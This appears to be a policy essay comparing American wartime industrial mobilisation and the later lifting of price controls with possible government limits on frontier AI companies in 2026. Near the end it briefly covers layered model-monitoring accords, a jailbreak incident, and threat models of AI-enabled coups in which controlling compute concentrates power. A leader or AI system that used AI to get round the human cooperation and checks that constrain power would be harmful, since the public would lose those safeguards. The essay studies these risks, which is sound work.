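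The retailer Montgomery Ward had obtained tens of thousands of priority ratings by presenting itself as essential to the war. When the War Labor Board ordered it to deal with a union, it argued that its main business had nothing to do with the war. In April 1944 soldiers carried its chairman, Sewell Avery, out of his Chicago office, and a photograph of it ran on front pages across the country. Gallup found that about 60 percent of Americans thought the seizure was a mistake.

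The government gave the company back within two weeks, and Avery went on defying the board. That December officials seized Montgomery Ward's property in nine cities and held it until October 1945. Seizure was slow and unpopular, and it took soldiers away from other work, so the threat could only work if few firms defied the government. Most manufacturers probably had more reason to fear losing their supply of metal than seizure.

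### Who got the contracts

In 1946 the Smaller War Plants Corporation, which Congress had set up to help small manufacturers, reported that a hundred companies had received two-thirds of the $175 billion in main war contracts signed between June 1940 and September 1944. General Motors alone had received about 8 percent of the total. The share of manufacturing workers employed by firms with fewer than 500 workers fell from 52 percent in 1939 to 38 percent in 1944.

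These figures somewhat overstate the concentration, because large contractors passed some of the work to smaller ones. Concentration also had practical reasons, since a small firm could not build a bomber and procurement officers with very little time preferred one large contract to fifty small ones. Still, a small manufacturer who lost his metal to a limitation order and could not get a war contract had a much worse bargain than General Motors.

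### Who deserves the credit

Arthur Herman's *Freedom's Forge* (2012) gives much of the credit to businessmen, above all Knudsen and the shipbuilder Henry Kaiser. In his account, American industry did so well because Washington offered it orders and profits and mostly let it organise the work. Good evidence supports part of this. Companies supplied the managers and engineers, and munitions output was rising fast while the government's system for rationing metal was still disorganised.

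But many of those companies had been unwilling to pay for the factories. Kahn (2020), in *World War II offers lessons—and warnings—for the coronavirus fight*, reports Wilson's view that most aircraft, tanks and ships came from new plants that the government financed and companies operated. Private investment fell from $18.1 billion in 1941 to $10.4 billion in 1942, while government investment rose from $10.8 billion to $28.5 billion, according to the Independent Institute. The government figure includes weapons, so it overstates the public share of new factories, but private investment did fall just as the war effort was growing fastest.

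American Affairs adds that government lawyers designed most of the Defense Plant Corporation, and describes Knudsen as out of his depth in finance. The article argues for a new government industrial bank, which is a reason to present the old one favorably, but the Curtiss-Wright episode supports its account. Knudsen had backed a loan that the company did not want.

Wilson also suggests why people remember the businessmen. His book *Destructive Creation* found that companies resented wartime regulation and campaigned aggressively to advertise their own contribution and play down the government's, according to UNC Charlotte's *Historian's Book Offers Fresh Look at Business Role in World War II* (2017).

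Paul Koistinen, whose work the Socialist Project history draws on, sees an alliance between the military and big business. Between the wars, the army planned with trade associations but did not consult unions. Corporate executives then filled the wartime agencies, and the largest firms got most of the contracts. The Alcoa deal fits this account well. But the alliance did not get everything it wanted. Roosevelt shelved the army's plan in 1939, and Congress passed a 90 percent tax and a law to claw back profits over the protests of business.

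In a University of Warwick lecture, Mark Harrison looks at American share prices around the outbreak of eight wars and crises and finds no sign that investors expected business as a whole to profit. That counts against the idea that business wanted war, but is a weak objection to Koistinen, since a few large contractors can gain while the average company loses.

Wilson's account fits the evidence best, because it explains both companies' refusals in 1940 and their profits in 1943. The government took on the risks companies would not carry and took back much of the profit. Koistinen is right that the largest companies could bargain for more.

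### The conditions for consent

Six conditions recur in this history, but they appeared together, and nobody can measure how much each contributed. They were not enough by themselves. Much of the financing was in place by early 1941, but car makers put off conversion until the government banned civilian car production after Pearl Harbor.

- Firms had an assured buyer. Machine-tool makers expanded once the government promised to take their output, whether or not a particular factory had ordered it.
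- The government limited their losses. This condition has the strongest evidence, because Curtiss-Wright returned for government financing in 1941, when it could lease a plant under the Defense Plant Corporation's simpler terms.
- Business helped to run the controls, which made orders more practical and easier to accept. As the aluminium shortage showed, the government needed its own sources of information as well.
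- Rivals faced the same rules. A car company could stop making cars without losing customers to a competitor, and a standard lease spared firms from holding out for a better one. Jones's special deal with Alcoa delayed the whole aluminium programme.
- The government could make refusal costly. It seldom seized a plant for refusing an order, but firms knew that it could, and that it controlled their supply of metal.
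- Firms expected the controls to end. In 1941 the president of the Investment Bankers Association was asking what would happen to the government's new factories after the emergency. Options to buy and the promised tax refund gave companies part of the answer, and the excess profits tax did end soon after the war, at the close of 1945.

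## What could make AI companies consent

In 1940 the American government wanted weapons, and manufacturers held back until it offered them terms. In the autumn of 2026 the positions were almost reversed, as the heads of several leading AI companies asked for limits on their own industry and the Trump administration mostly refused. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported that lawmakers and White House officials had come to see AI leaders as a political liability. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

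Most of the conditions that led wartime firms to consent are weak or missing for AI companies, so even companies that ask for a limit might stop supporting it once it costs them serious money.

### The wartime conditions today

Wartime firms had an assured buyer in the federal government. In 1943 it bought 44 percent of American output, including almost everything car makers produced. AI companies sell mostly to private customers. *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026), by the writer Benjamin Todd, puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. In 2025 each company signed a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Even if both had earned the full amount in a single year, the total would have been 0.4 percent of that revenue. Other agencies and contractors buy AI too, but federal purchases would have to be more than ten times the size of these two agreements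 to reach 5 percent. Chip makers and cloud providers have an assured market while chips are scarce, but AI companies provide it.

In wartime the government also limited firms' losses by paying for about two-thirds of new industrial capacity. Private investors now pay for nearly all AI computing capacity. CNAS puts private AI spending at $23,000 for each dollar of the public research programme, which implies a private total of about $690 billion. In September OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). That is about as much as the Pentagon requested for all Defense Production Act programmes in 2027.

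Washington also no longer attaches conditions to the tax break it bargained with in 1940. Since July 2025, companies have been able to deduct the full cost of AI chips in the first year. Chip makers also get a 35 percent tax credit on American factories, but the 2025 law limited it to factories begun by the end of 2026. If Congress extends the credit, it could ask for something in return.

A crash would give the government more leverage. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for data-centre loans and withdrew the idea after heavy criticism. If demand fell and data centres stood empty, companies might ask for that kind of help again and accept conditions they would refuse today.

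Business helped run the wartime controls, and AI companies have even more influence because they largely set their own rules. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now wants agencies to use for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: a company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks both, and a committee of independent directors oversees all of it. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties.

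Officials who rely on the companies for information could repeat the mistake of 1940, when officials believed Alcoa's claims about aluminium. Cloud providers might be a second source, since Amazon reportedly warned officials about the jailbreak that led to the June order against Anthropic. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* suggests that cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators". But Amazon sells its own AI models, so officials would need to check what it told them about a customer that is also a competitor.

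The wartime ban on making cars covered every American car maker. Congress could write limits that covered every American AI company, but it has no power over Chinese ones, so American companies may worry about losing ground to them. Chip makers have a similar worry about Huawei. Cloud providers may mind limits least, since they can rent a chip to somebody else while demand exceeds supply.

The government can penalize an uncooperative company without seizing anything. Export controls apply to AI models and chips, and agencies can stop buying from a company. The Cairo Review predicts that officials will look for such tools if a lab refuses to cooperate. So far, though, the company that has pushed hardest for regulation has also been hurt most by these tools. Other companies could conclude that cooperating offers little protection.

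Finally, firms in 1942 expected the controls to end with the war. AI has no comparable end point, and limits might tighten as models improve. The Cairo Review, like the writers who predict soft nationalization, predicts that state control will grow in stages. A company that believes this forecast has a reason to oppose even a reporting rule it could easily tolerate, because stricter controls may follow.

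### What the companies have done

Employees of AI companies acted before their bosses did. On 28 July more than 1,100 of them asked the US government, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI threatened humanity.

Days later, on 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed. The whole sequence took nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Altman said that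 pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would still be rapid.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The executives have therefore accepted much less than the car makers had to in 1942.

Their most concrete step was to let in independent evaluators. Amodei proposed giving them offices, badges and company laptops, and Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six staff from METR, the nonprofit that measures AI time horizons, had employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other organisations, each with a defined scope, and it can ask them to delay publication.

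Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. Bank examiners represent a government that can fine or close a bank, but the evaluators are there because the company agreed to have them. The evaluators' main power is to publish what they find, which could still be valuable to officials.

### Whether the leaders want to shut out rivals

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry uses its regulator to protect itself from competition. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks had earlier suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". Doescher (2026) makes a financial version of the regulatory capture argument in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*. He argues that Anthropic cannot afford to lose its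 place in what is effectively an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing extremely fast.

Some people who want more regulation are suspicious too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but points out that his company is winning the race, was preparing to sell shares and had made a profit two quarters in a row. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself.

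The critics are right that a limit slowing every company equally keeps the leader ahead, and that a large company can pay for compliance lawyers more easily than a small one.

But if the slowdown were simply a plan by the leaders to protect their lead, Musk should have opposed it, because his company's models trail Anthropic's and OpenAI's. A rule that makes a company wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one would also hold back the company with the strongest model most, and would not delay a start-up far from the frontier. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for safety reasons, although only the company can know how much. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but the warning proves little because lawyers list even remote risks in a prospectus.

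The companies' motives are probably mixed, but Congress can judge a bill without knowing exactly what they are. General Motors gained from the wartime locomotive order whether or not the company had wanted it. Legislators can ask whether the bill exempts smaller developers, whether a newcomer would get a decision as quickly as OpenAI would, and who writes the tests.

Sacks also argues that companies that want to slow down do not need Washington's permission, a point Bolt (2026) reports with approval in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. Altman partly agrees. He said OpenAI did not have to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to work on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Companies can use evaluators and run safety tests without waiting, but a company that holds back a finished model alone loses customers to its rivals.

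Suppose each of several similar companies has a new model ready. Over 90 days, each model would attract $1 billion of new spending on AI and $1.5 billion from rivals' customers. These numbers are invented.

| Change in one company's revenue over 90 days, $ billion | Nobody waits | It waits alone | Everyone waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| New spending on AI | +1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Customers won from rivals | +1.5 | 0 | 0 |
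| Customers lost to rivals | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Total | +1.0 | −1.5 | 0 |

The company loses $2.5 billion if it waits alone and $1 billion if the others wait too, compared with nobody waiting. The companies can therefore sincerely want a limit and still refuse to impose it on themselves. Ford faced the same problem with Chevrolet in 1941.

### What the state could offer

Equal limits on all competitors are the cheapest thing a government could offer AI companies, because the Treasury would pay only the inspectors' salaries. Customers would get better models later and might pay more for existing ones. The limits would be worth more to the companies if they also covered China. Amodei has proposed talks with Beijing and argues that slowing down from extremely fast to somewhat fast would give up little strategic advantage, though nobody can test that claim in advance.

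Companies might also want permission to agree on limits among themselves. Rivals who jointly decide to release products more slowly may be breaking antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to restrict output together. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a suit that accuses the four companies of doing this at the expense of paying subscribers. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked several contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law is enough to distinguish real safety cooperation from a cartel, or whether a slowdown needs special protection.

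The companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety rules and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and want a different structure for safety talks.

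The Defense Production Act offers something narrower, a defence against antitrust suits. The government can bring competitors together and approve a written *voluntary agreement* among them, and the defence covers what members do under it. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work, and an agreement lasts at most five years. Officials have to attend the meetings and keep records.

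On 11 June Trump invoked this provision for munitions suppliers. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official responsible for the defence industry, said it would let them work together on supply problems and "essentially collude" (Roque, 2026, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*). The Pentagon wanted to make more munitions, but an agreement to slow AI down would be as hard to justify on defence grounds as a compulsory order under the Act.

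A voluntary agreement would be better suited to some other tasks, such as sharing warnings about jailbreaks or designing common safety tests. Meta could decline to join, and the public would bear the risk that companies use the meetings to discuss prices or divide up customers. The government would also have to consult Ferguson or his successor, and Ferguson currently looks unlikely to help.

Protection from lawsuits might attract companies more than antitrust cover. Congress could cap the damages a company owes if it has met government safety standards. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 did something like this for nuclear power. Reactor owners buy insurance and share the cost of a larger accident up to a limit, and Congress decides how to handle damages beyond it. If damages exceeded a cap for AI companies, the people harmed would not be fully compensated unless taxpayers paid the rest. Companies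 would also have less reason to be careful, and the public would learn less, because lawsuits often reveal documents that a company would never publish.

Power and building sites matter most to cloud providers, which may wait years for a grid connection. Washington can offer federal land and faster permits, and can press grid operators to connect certain projects first. If electricity supply doesn't keep up, other customers' bills will rise, and November's local votes show how unpopular that would be. The government could limit the increase by requiring builders to supply their own power plants, and could also require them to set aside a share of the new compute for public use.

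The government could become a much larger customer. At the March 2026 market price of just over $5 an hour, renting 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips for a year would cost about $4.4 billion, nearly 150 times the $30 million Congress approved for the public research programme. This would give researchers and safety testers more compute, and give officials some influence over the companies that supplied it. While chips are scarce, it would also push up prices for everyone else, and if a glut followed, taxpayers would be paying for idle machines. Chip makers would probably value a promise to buy in 2029 more than another order now, because they worry about whether demand will last. The government used pool orders to address the same worry among machine tool makers during the war.

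Trump has also shown interest in public stakes in the leading AI companies, according to The Cairo Review, and the government already owns part of the chip maker Intel. Shares would let taxpayers gain from the companies' growth, as taxes and contract renegotiation did during the war. But a government that owned part of OpenAI would lose money whenever its regulator delayed an OpenAI model. A Senate panel wants an oversight board for the Pentagon's stakes, Williams (2026) reports in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies*. Any stake in a frontier AI company would need at least such a board and a regulator who did not answer to the officials managing the shares.

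### How a company could refuse

AI companies would find it difficult to move abroad. American export controls apply to advanced chips around the world, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from other companies that would have to move with them. Their customers can leave more easily. The Cairo Review warns that unpredictable American intervention makes open models, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive. A foreign bank that lost access to Fable 5 in June might well keep a Chinese model in reserve.

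A lawsuit is more likely, even from a company that supports limits in principle. Wartime firms generally obeyed first and argued afterwards, and the Supreme Court did not rule on renegotiation until 1948. A company today could ask a judge to suspend an order on the day it arrived. If the order required a 90-day wait, a 90-day suspension would have the same effect as winning the case.

It is hard to say whether limits would make staff more or less likely to leave. Coxon left because he thought AI was moving dangerously fast. If strict limits covered all American companies, researchers could not escape them by moving from OpenAI to Meta, but some who want to work on the strongest models might go to a foreign laboratory. The July letter suggests that many others would welcome a limit, though the signatories are only part of the industry's workforce.

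Investors are a bigger obstacle. Basu reports that Anthropic's prospectus laid out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion. At 25 times yearly profit, a $2 trillion company has to earn $80 billion a year. In July, Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue was running at about $100 billion a year. Investors who pay that much are counting on several more years of fast growth, and a limit imposed after they buy takes away some of that growth. They would accept a limit more easily if they knew about it before buying.

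Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, which lets their directors weigh a public purpose against profit. OpenAI also put off its share sale, saying it wanted to be able to "make confident safety decisions". Both companies have more freedom to disappoint investors than an ordinary company does, but they still need investors while they have to raise tens of billions of dollars for chips.

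### Paying companies to hold back

Washington paid wartime firms to expand, so their consent is little evidence of whether a company would agree to produce less. The United States has sometimes paid producers to hold back, as it did from 1933, when it paid farmers to plant fewer acres. But farmers wanted smaller harvests because prices had collapsed, while AI companies have more customers than they can serve.

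Because compute is scarce, a company that postpones a training run can rent out the chips or use them to serve its own customers, and Anthropic and OpenAI both have customers waiting for more. Private demand could then do part of what war contracts did for Ford. A company that had already trained a new model and was waiting to release it would benefit only by selling more of its old one.

The length of the limit would probably matter most. In the invented example, one shared wait of 90 days costs each company $1 billion. Suppose a company would otherwise have released a similar model every quarter, each adding another $1 billion a quarter in new spending. A year-long freeze would cost it $1 billion in the first quarter, $2 billion in the second, $3 billion in the third and $4 billion in the fourth, for a total of $10 billion, ten times the cost of a single wait. Compensating five such companies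 would take $50 billion a year, and voters might reasonably ask why they were paying some of the world's richest companies not to build something dangerous.

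## How the controls were given up, and what stayed

American firms and workers accepted the wartime controls expecting them to be temporary, and most were. The government dropped its main production controls within about two weeks of Japan's surrender in August 1945, and nearly all its price ceilings fifteen months later. But Britain rationed meat until 1954, and India turned its wartime supply controls into a permanent law that it still uses, so victory alone does not explain why a government gives up emergency powers.

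### The exit of 1918

American planners in 1945 remembered that lifting price controls had gone badly after the previous war. After the armistice of November 1918, Washington let its patchy controls lapse, although many people feared a slump and wanted to keep them. The economy boomed instead, as firms rushed to rebuild their stocks and workers won raises to catch up with past inflation. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, consumer prices rose 17.3 percent a year until June 1920, almost as fast as during the war. Local "fair-price committees" got some sugar merchants to promise refunds but did not stop the rise. A severe recession followed, and by September 1922 prices had fallen by more than 20 percent.

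The controls of 1918 were so limited that keeping them might not have prevented the postwar inflation. But the episode convinced many officials that price ceilings should outlast the next war. Others expected mass unemployment once war spending stopped, so the government prepared for both inflation and unemployment.

### The quarrel over restarting civilian production

By late 1943 some metals were no longer scarce, and Donald Nelson, chairman of the War Production Board, wanted to let firms with idle workers make civilian goods again. The army and navy objected that civilian jobs would tempt workers away from war plants and that munitions output was behind schedule every month. *Postlude to War*, the last part of the Budget Bureau's history, accepts that output was behind schedule but notes evidence that the forces never ran short of supplies.

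In June 1944 Nelson announced a "spot authorization" plan, which would let a firm make a restricted product if local officials agreed that it had workers and machines the war did not need. The army appealed to James Byrnes, who coordinated the war agencies for Roosevelt, and Byrnes delayed the plan until 15 August. The armed services then asked Roosevelt to remove Nelson, and Roosevelt sent him on a mission to China. Nelson's successor, Julius Krug, kept the plan.

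Some manufacturers also worried about their rivals and thought no firm in an industry should restart until all of them could. Nelson called that idea "fair and convenient" but physically impossible.

By February 1945 officials had approved 4,989 of 6,593 applications, covering about $710 million of goods, according to the War Production Board. Firms with fewer than 50 workers sent in 72 percent of the applications. But stiff German resistance in autumn 1944 led the armed forces to order more weapons, and on 1 December the board and the services announced much stricter rules. Officials then refused 38 percent of applications, up from 16 percent. Firms produced only a fraction of what officials had approved. The board found that they had mostly used part-time workers and idle hours, so the military's fear of losing labour was unfounded, at least for a plan this cautious. The Pentagon would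 probably resist giving up a ration of compute for similar reasons, even if it had enough.

### Settling the contracts

War contracts tied up firms' cash in half-finished weapons and filled their factories with government machines. To prevent a repeat of 1918, the U.S. Congress passed the Contract Settlement Act, which became law on 1 July 1944. Under the act, agencies could negotiate settlements, which the government's chief auditor could reopen only for fraud. Firms could get advances while they waited, and the government had to remove its property within 60 days of receiving a list of it.

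The War Department cancelled 70,848 contracts in August 1945 alone. By the end of the year, agencies had settled all but 52,000 of the 303,000 contracts they had cancelled during the war, and almost half of the $64 billion claimed. Fewer than 6 percent of requests to clear a plant took longer than 60 days. Light auditing presumably cost taxpayers some money, but it let factories restart.

Selling the government's surplus property went much worse. Congress gave priority to federal agencies, states, veterans, farmers and small businesses, and put the sales under a three-member board that could not agree on policy. By the end of 1945 the government had sold $2.9 billion of its $12.9 billion surplus. About a third of what remained was aircraft that nobody would buy.

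### August 1945

On 9 August Truman wrote to Krug asking him to keep some controls for the time being, including limits on hoarding and priorities for breaking bottlenecks. In the letter, published by the Truman Library (1945), he asked the board's staff to be "good soldiers" and stay. Presidents rarely have to ask an agency to keep its power. Krug thought his board's authority covered only the war, and many of his officials had jobs in business to go back to.

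On 16 August the government ended its controls on where people worked and its rationing of petrol, fuel oil and canned food. By 20 August the board had abolished 210 orders, including those on radios, refrigerators and trucks. *U.S. Controls*, a press dispatch, also reports Krug's warning that restrictions could return. The Controlled Materials Plan, which had rationed steel, copper and aluminium, was gone by the end of the month. The board, which once employed 22,000 people according to Time's *Government Swan Song*, closed on 3 November. A smaller agency took over about 60 remaining orders, mostly on textiles, building and a few scarce materials.

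More than 2.5 million workers left war jobs in the month after the surrender, yet unemployment averaged only about 4 percent in 1946. Households had savings and had not been able to buy a new car for four years. Many women left paid work, not always by choice, and veterans went to college at public expense.

Lifting the controls quickly caused problems. Officials removed most limits on building in October 1945 but had to restore them the next March, because shops and cinemas were taking materials needed for veterans' houses. The Office of Price Administration (OPA) complained in its *Seventeenth Quarterly Report for the Period Ended March 31, 1946* that it had to allow price increases that production controls would have made unnecessary.

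### The end of price control

The price control law was due to expire on 30 June 1946. The OPA's *Eighteenth Quarterly Report for the Period Ended June 30, 1946* found that wholesale prices had risen nearly nine times as fast per month that spring as in the previous three years. Congress passed an extension that would have raised ceilings enough for manufacturers to earn their 1941 profit on every major product. Truman vetoed it on 29 June, and all the ceilings lapsed, including those on rents.

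An index of 28 basic commodities rose 24.8 percent in the next 26 days, after rising 13.1 percent in the three years before. Truman gave these figures in a message on 25 July, when he reluctantly signed a somewhat better bill (Truman Library, 1946). The table shows what shoppers paid in the middle of each month, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumers' Prices in the United States 1942-48* (1949).

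| Month | All consumer prices, % change | Food, % change | Ceilings |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1946 | +5.9 | +13.8 | None until 25 July |
| August | +2.1 | +3.3 | Restored, but not on most food |
| September | +1.2 | +1.7 | Back on meat |
| October | +1.9 | +3.4 | Off meat from mid-month |
| November | +2.4 | +4.3 | Nearly all ended on 9 November |
| December | +0.7 | −1.0 | Rents, sugar and rice only |
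| January 1947 | 0.0 | −1.1 | Same |
| February | −0.1 | −0.8 | Same |
| March | +2.0 | +3.9 | Same |

Over the nine months, consumer prices rose 17.3 percent and food prices rose 30 percent, while rents, which officials still controlled, rose half a percent. Part of the increase was a cost that taxpayers had already been paying through subsidies. The end of those subsidies accounted for more than half of the rise in flour prices and about half of the rise in beef prices.

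The meat trade brought the system down. The new ceilings would have cut meat prices by more than 20 percent, and farmers kept their animals off the market. Time reported that about two out of three butcher shops in New York City closed and that some black marketeers told government inspectors to leave. In a September statement published by the Truman Library (1946), Truman attributed the shortage to the summer, when farmers had rushed half-fattened cattle to market before the ceilings could return, leaving fewer for the autumn. The economics writer Henry Hazlitt blamed price control itself, and in *Meat and the Speed of Decontrol* he predicted that prices would settle within months of its end.

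Hazlitt was right that farmers would not sell at the ceiling price, and meat prices did dip that December. But Americans had bought meat under ceilings for years, though many paid black-market prices. In 1946, sellers had just seen the ceilings lapse once and had good reason to expect them to lapse again. Shortages can be worse under a control that everyone expects to lapse than under a firm control or no control.

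Connecticut's congressmen warned Truman that voters would talk about nothing but meat, according to Time's *The Beefsteak Election*. He considered another price holiday, higher price ceilings and seizing the packing houses, but rejected them all in a speech on 14 October (the text is at the Truman Library). He then lifted price controls on meat. Three weeks later the Republicans won both houses of Congress. In *Statement by the President Upon Terminating Price and Wage Controls*, issued on 9 November, Truman (1946) explained that sellers of other goods were holding them back in the hope that their prices would be decontrolled next. He kept rent control because tenants had nowhere else to go.

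### Four other countries

Canada took longer to lift its controls. Its parliament passed a transitional powers law in 1945, and officials lifted controls on groups of goods as supplies recovered, withdrawing subsidies along the way. Most price ceilings were gone by the autumn of 1947, though the government restored a few that winter, including one on butter. Canadian consumer prices rose about 30 percent between 1945 and 1948, only slightly less than the rise of about a third in the United States. Planned decontrol spread out the increase but prevented little of it, partly because Canada imported so much from the United States.

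Britain's new Labour government got Parliament to pass a law in December 1945 that kept many wartime powers for five years. In August 1947, when the country was running out of dollars to pay for imports, Parliament widened the purposes for which ministers could use them. Churchill, then in opposition, called the change a blank cheque for totalitarian government. Ministers rationed bread from 1946 to 1948, though it had not been rationed during the war. They ended sweet rationing in April 1949, but shops could not meet the demand, and ministers brought it back that August. A Conservative government ended the last food rationing, of meat, in July 1954.

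Labour kept controls partly because it wanted to plan the economy. West Germany was poorer and more heavily bombed, but its shops filled quickly after it freed many prices and introduced a new currency in June 1948. Britain's shortages made its controls easier to defend but did not require all of them.

In Australia, the federal government had broad control of the economy only while national defence required it. In August 1944 it asked voters for fourteen extra powers for five years after the war, but only 46 percent agreed. In May 1948 it asked for permanent power over rents and prices, and about 41 percent agreed. The states then took over both controls. In 1949 the High Court struck down federal petrol rationing because the war could no longer justify it.

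India, by contrast, kept many of its wartime controls. The colonial government had controlled food, cloth and other goods under wartime rules, and the Essential Supplies (Temporary Powers) Act continued these controls in 1946. At Gandhi's urging, newly independent India's government freed food prices in late 1947, but they rose so fast that it restored controls within a year. Parliament kept extending the temporary act until 1955, then amended the constitution and passed the Essential Commodities Act. That act still lets the government license traders, fix prices and limit stocks, and officials used it for face masks in 2020.

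### What stayed in the United States

Several wartime measures outlived the war, and some are now so familiar that few people connect them with it.

- Employers began withholding income tax from pay in 1943, and they still do. The number of Americans who owed income tax rose about tenfold during the war.
- Washington controlled some rents into the 1950s. New York then ran its own system, which still covers a few old tenancies.
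- The 1942 wage controls exempted reasonable insurance and pension benefits, so firms offered health insurance to attract workers. Coverage grew even faster after the war, helped by a tax exemption that Congress confirmed in 1954.
- Congress won farmers over in 1942 by guaranteeing support prices for two years after the war. Farm price supports never went away.
- Legal powers survived too. A clause on foreign property in the First War Powers Act had no end date, and the American embargo on Cuba still rests on the law it amended.

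### Does government ever shrink back?

Robert Higgs, the economic historian who criticised the wartime price ceilings, argues in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government grows like a ratchet. It expands in a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but not to the size it would otherwise have been. Agencies and the people they serve defend their gains, court rulings remain as precedents, and voters get used to officials deciding more. His argument covers the scope of official power as well as spending.

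Federal purchases seem to support Higgs, since they were 6.6 percent of GDP in 1940 and 10.3 percent in 1947. But defence purchases were about 2.7 percent of GDP in 1940 and 8.5 percent in 1947, so civilian purchases fell from about 3.9 percent to 1.8. The lasting growth was in the armed forces, and critics of the ratchet can reasonably attribute it to the occupation of Germany and Japan and the rivalry with the Soviet Union. They can also cite Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars and built one of the largest governments in the West. Higgs's defenders can answer that purchases exclude veterans' benefits and interest on the war debt, and that postwar governments could hardly have paid for so much without the wartime income tax.

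Higgs's claim fits direct controls poorly. By the end of 1946 the American government had given up the powers to ban products, ration metal, cap most prices and keep workers in their jobs. But when the Korean War began, Congress restored many of these powers in eleven weeks, using the old laws as a model. Higgs can count that as a ratchet, but it may also mean that giving up a control is less risky than it looks, since a government that has run one before can quickly rebuild it.

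Taxes and benefits survived because each funded something or had a group ready to defend it, while limits on organised businesses mostly did not last. If an AI transition followed the same pattern, a tax on compute or a public AI service would be more likely to last than a ban on releasing models.

### Why governments let go

Comparing the five countries suggests that plentiful supplies mattered most. The United States and Canada had undamaged factories and enough food. Britain and India did not, and in both countries the first attempt at decontrol sometimes went wrong.

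A clear end to the war mattered most for the American production orders. The War Production Board believed it was legally required to relax any restriction no longer needed for the war. A law's stated purpose can therefore limit officials even before the law expires, if they take that purpose seriously. A legislature can also change the purpose, as Parliament did in Britain.

Expiry dates worked when the people who had to renew a law disagreed. Without the June 1946 deadline, Truman could have kept the old price ceilings by vetoing any bill to weaken them. In India nearly everyone in power wanted the controls, so the deadlines changed little.

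Courts decided the question of decontrol in Australia, where the constitution gave them the authority to do so. In Britain, judges criticised the police in 1951 for still demanding wartime identity cards, and the government scrapped the cards the next year. Judges had little effect on decontrol in the United States.

Business lobbying helped end American price control, and the National Association of Manufacturers reportedly spent about $3 million on the effort in 1946. But large majorities still supported price ceilings in polls that spring, and Truman gave in only when shops ran out of meat. Some businesses also lobbied for controls, because they wanted priority for scarce materials.

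### No surrender date

Most of these causes would be weaker in an AI transition. No surrender will mark its end, and governments could cite the new models released every few months as reasons to extend controls. The shortage of compute may end, but people may still fear what AI can do. Companies would certainly lobby to end any limits on them. But if they had come to depend on the government for chips or protection from rivals, they might lobby to keep the limits.

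Controls on AI would also be harder to lift than the wartime ones. In 1945, steel freed from war production went into cars that people were waiting for. If a government suddenly lifted a year-long limit on training and releasing AI models, several companies might release much stronger models in the same week, leaving hospitals, banks and software companies little time to prepare. And if AI had already reduced the number of jobs, support for displaced workers would have to continue after the controls ended.

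### When AI strengthens the controller

Wartime governments needed many people to cooperate. Even with its many volunteers, the OPA could not make farmers sell cattle. This dependence protected the public, because a control stopped working when enough people refused to obey it. AI could do much of the work of clerks, inspectors and investigators, and perhaps eventually of soldiers. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that leaders who no longer need other people's cooperation could seize or keep power much more easily.

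Control of compute would add to this risk, because whoever allocates it decides who has the strongest AI. A president could favour loyal agencies or a friendly company while courts, journalists and the opposition had only weaker models. The Pentagon has already pressed Anthropic to drop a contract term against the mass surveillance of Americans. The government gave legal reasons, but the dispute shows that such terms are not a reliable safeguard.

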